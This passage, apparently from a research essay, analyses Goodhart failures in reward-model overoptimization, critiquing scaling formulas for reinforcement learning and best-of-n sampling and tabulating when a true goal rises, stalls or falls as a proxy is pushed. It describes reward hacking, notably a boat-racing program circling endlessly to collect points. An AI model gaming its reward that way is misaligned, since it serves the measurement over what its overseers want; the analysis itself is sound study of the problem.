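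The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), has two problems that the formula for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), does not. First, when d is below 1 the logarithm is negative, so a larger β raises the gold score, which an extremal failure should not do. Second, measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would leave the curve unchanged but shift part of β into α, so the apparent amount of regressional Goodhart would change even though the models had not.

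Kwa and colleagues attribute the same decline to errors that depend on the goal. They don't use the four categories, and the decline could be a regressional effect with dependent noise or an extremal one, depending on why bad answers get large errors. They wonder whether developers could build reward models whose errors are independent of what people value.

Even a simple failure can fit two categories. The standard example in *Take Goodhart Seriously* is a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. This failure could be extremal, because ordinary players never circle for so long, or causal, because collecting points does not bring a boat closer to the finish. Neither label would show whether the program had become worse at racing or had never learned to race.

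### Conditions and outcomes

Where the goal ends up depends less on the category than on whether large errors tend to go with bad outcomes, and whether raising the proxy uses up something the goal needs. These often occur together, since a proxy that rises by harming the goal is most wrong where the goal is worst. If neither is true, the goal may stall or lose everything it gained, but it should not end below its starting level. If either is true, the goal can end below that level even when the error is plain noise, as in the example where only poor candidates had noisy scores.

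| Category | Condition | Outcome for the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Independent error with a tail thinner than exponential | Keeps rising | Bell-curve luck in an exam |
| Regressional | Independent exponential error, and a goal with a thinner tail | Rises, then stalls | Exponential luck in the same exam |
| Regressional | Independent error with a tail much heavier than the goal's | Rises, then declines, at worst to the starting level | Power-law luck |
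| Regressional | Larger errors for worse candidates | Can fall below the start | Noisy scores only for poor candidates |
| Extremal | Beyond the familiar range, the proxy no longer affects the goal | Rises, then stalls | Answers longer than they need to be, if length costs nothing |
| Extremal | Beyond the familiar range, a higher proxy lowers the goal | Declines, and falls below the start if pushed far enough | Sugar |
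| Causal | The push doesn't affect the goal | Stalls from the outset | Carrying an umbrella to make it rain |
| Causal | The push improves a shared cause | Rises, then stalls | General test-taking skills |
| Causal | The push costs something the goal needs | Declines or falls below the start | Avoiding the doctor |
| Adversarial | Manipulation changes only the measurement | Stalls, or improves less than it would have | Players who exaggerate their height |
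| Adversarial | Manipulators raise the proxy at the goal's expense | Can fall below the start | Breeding cobras for the reward |
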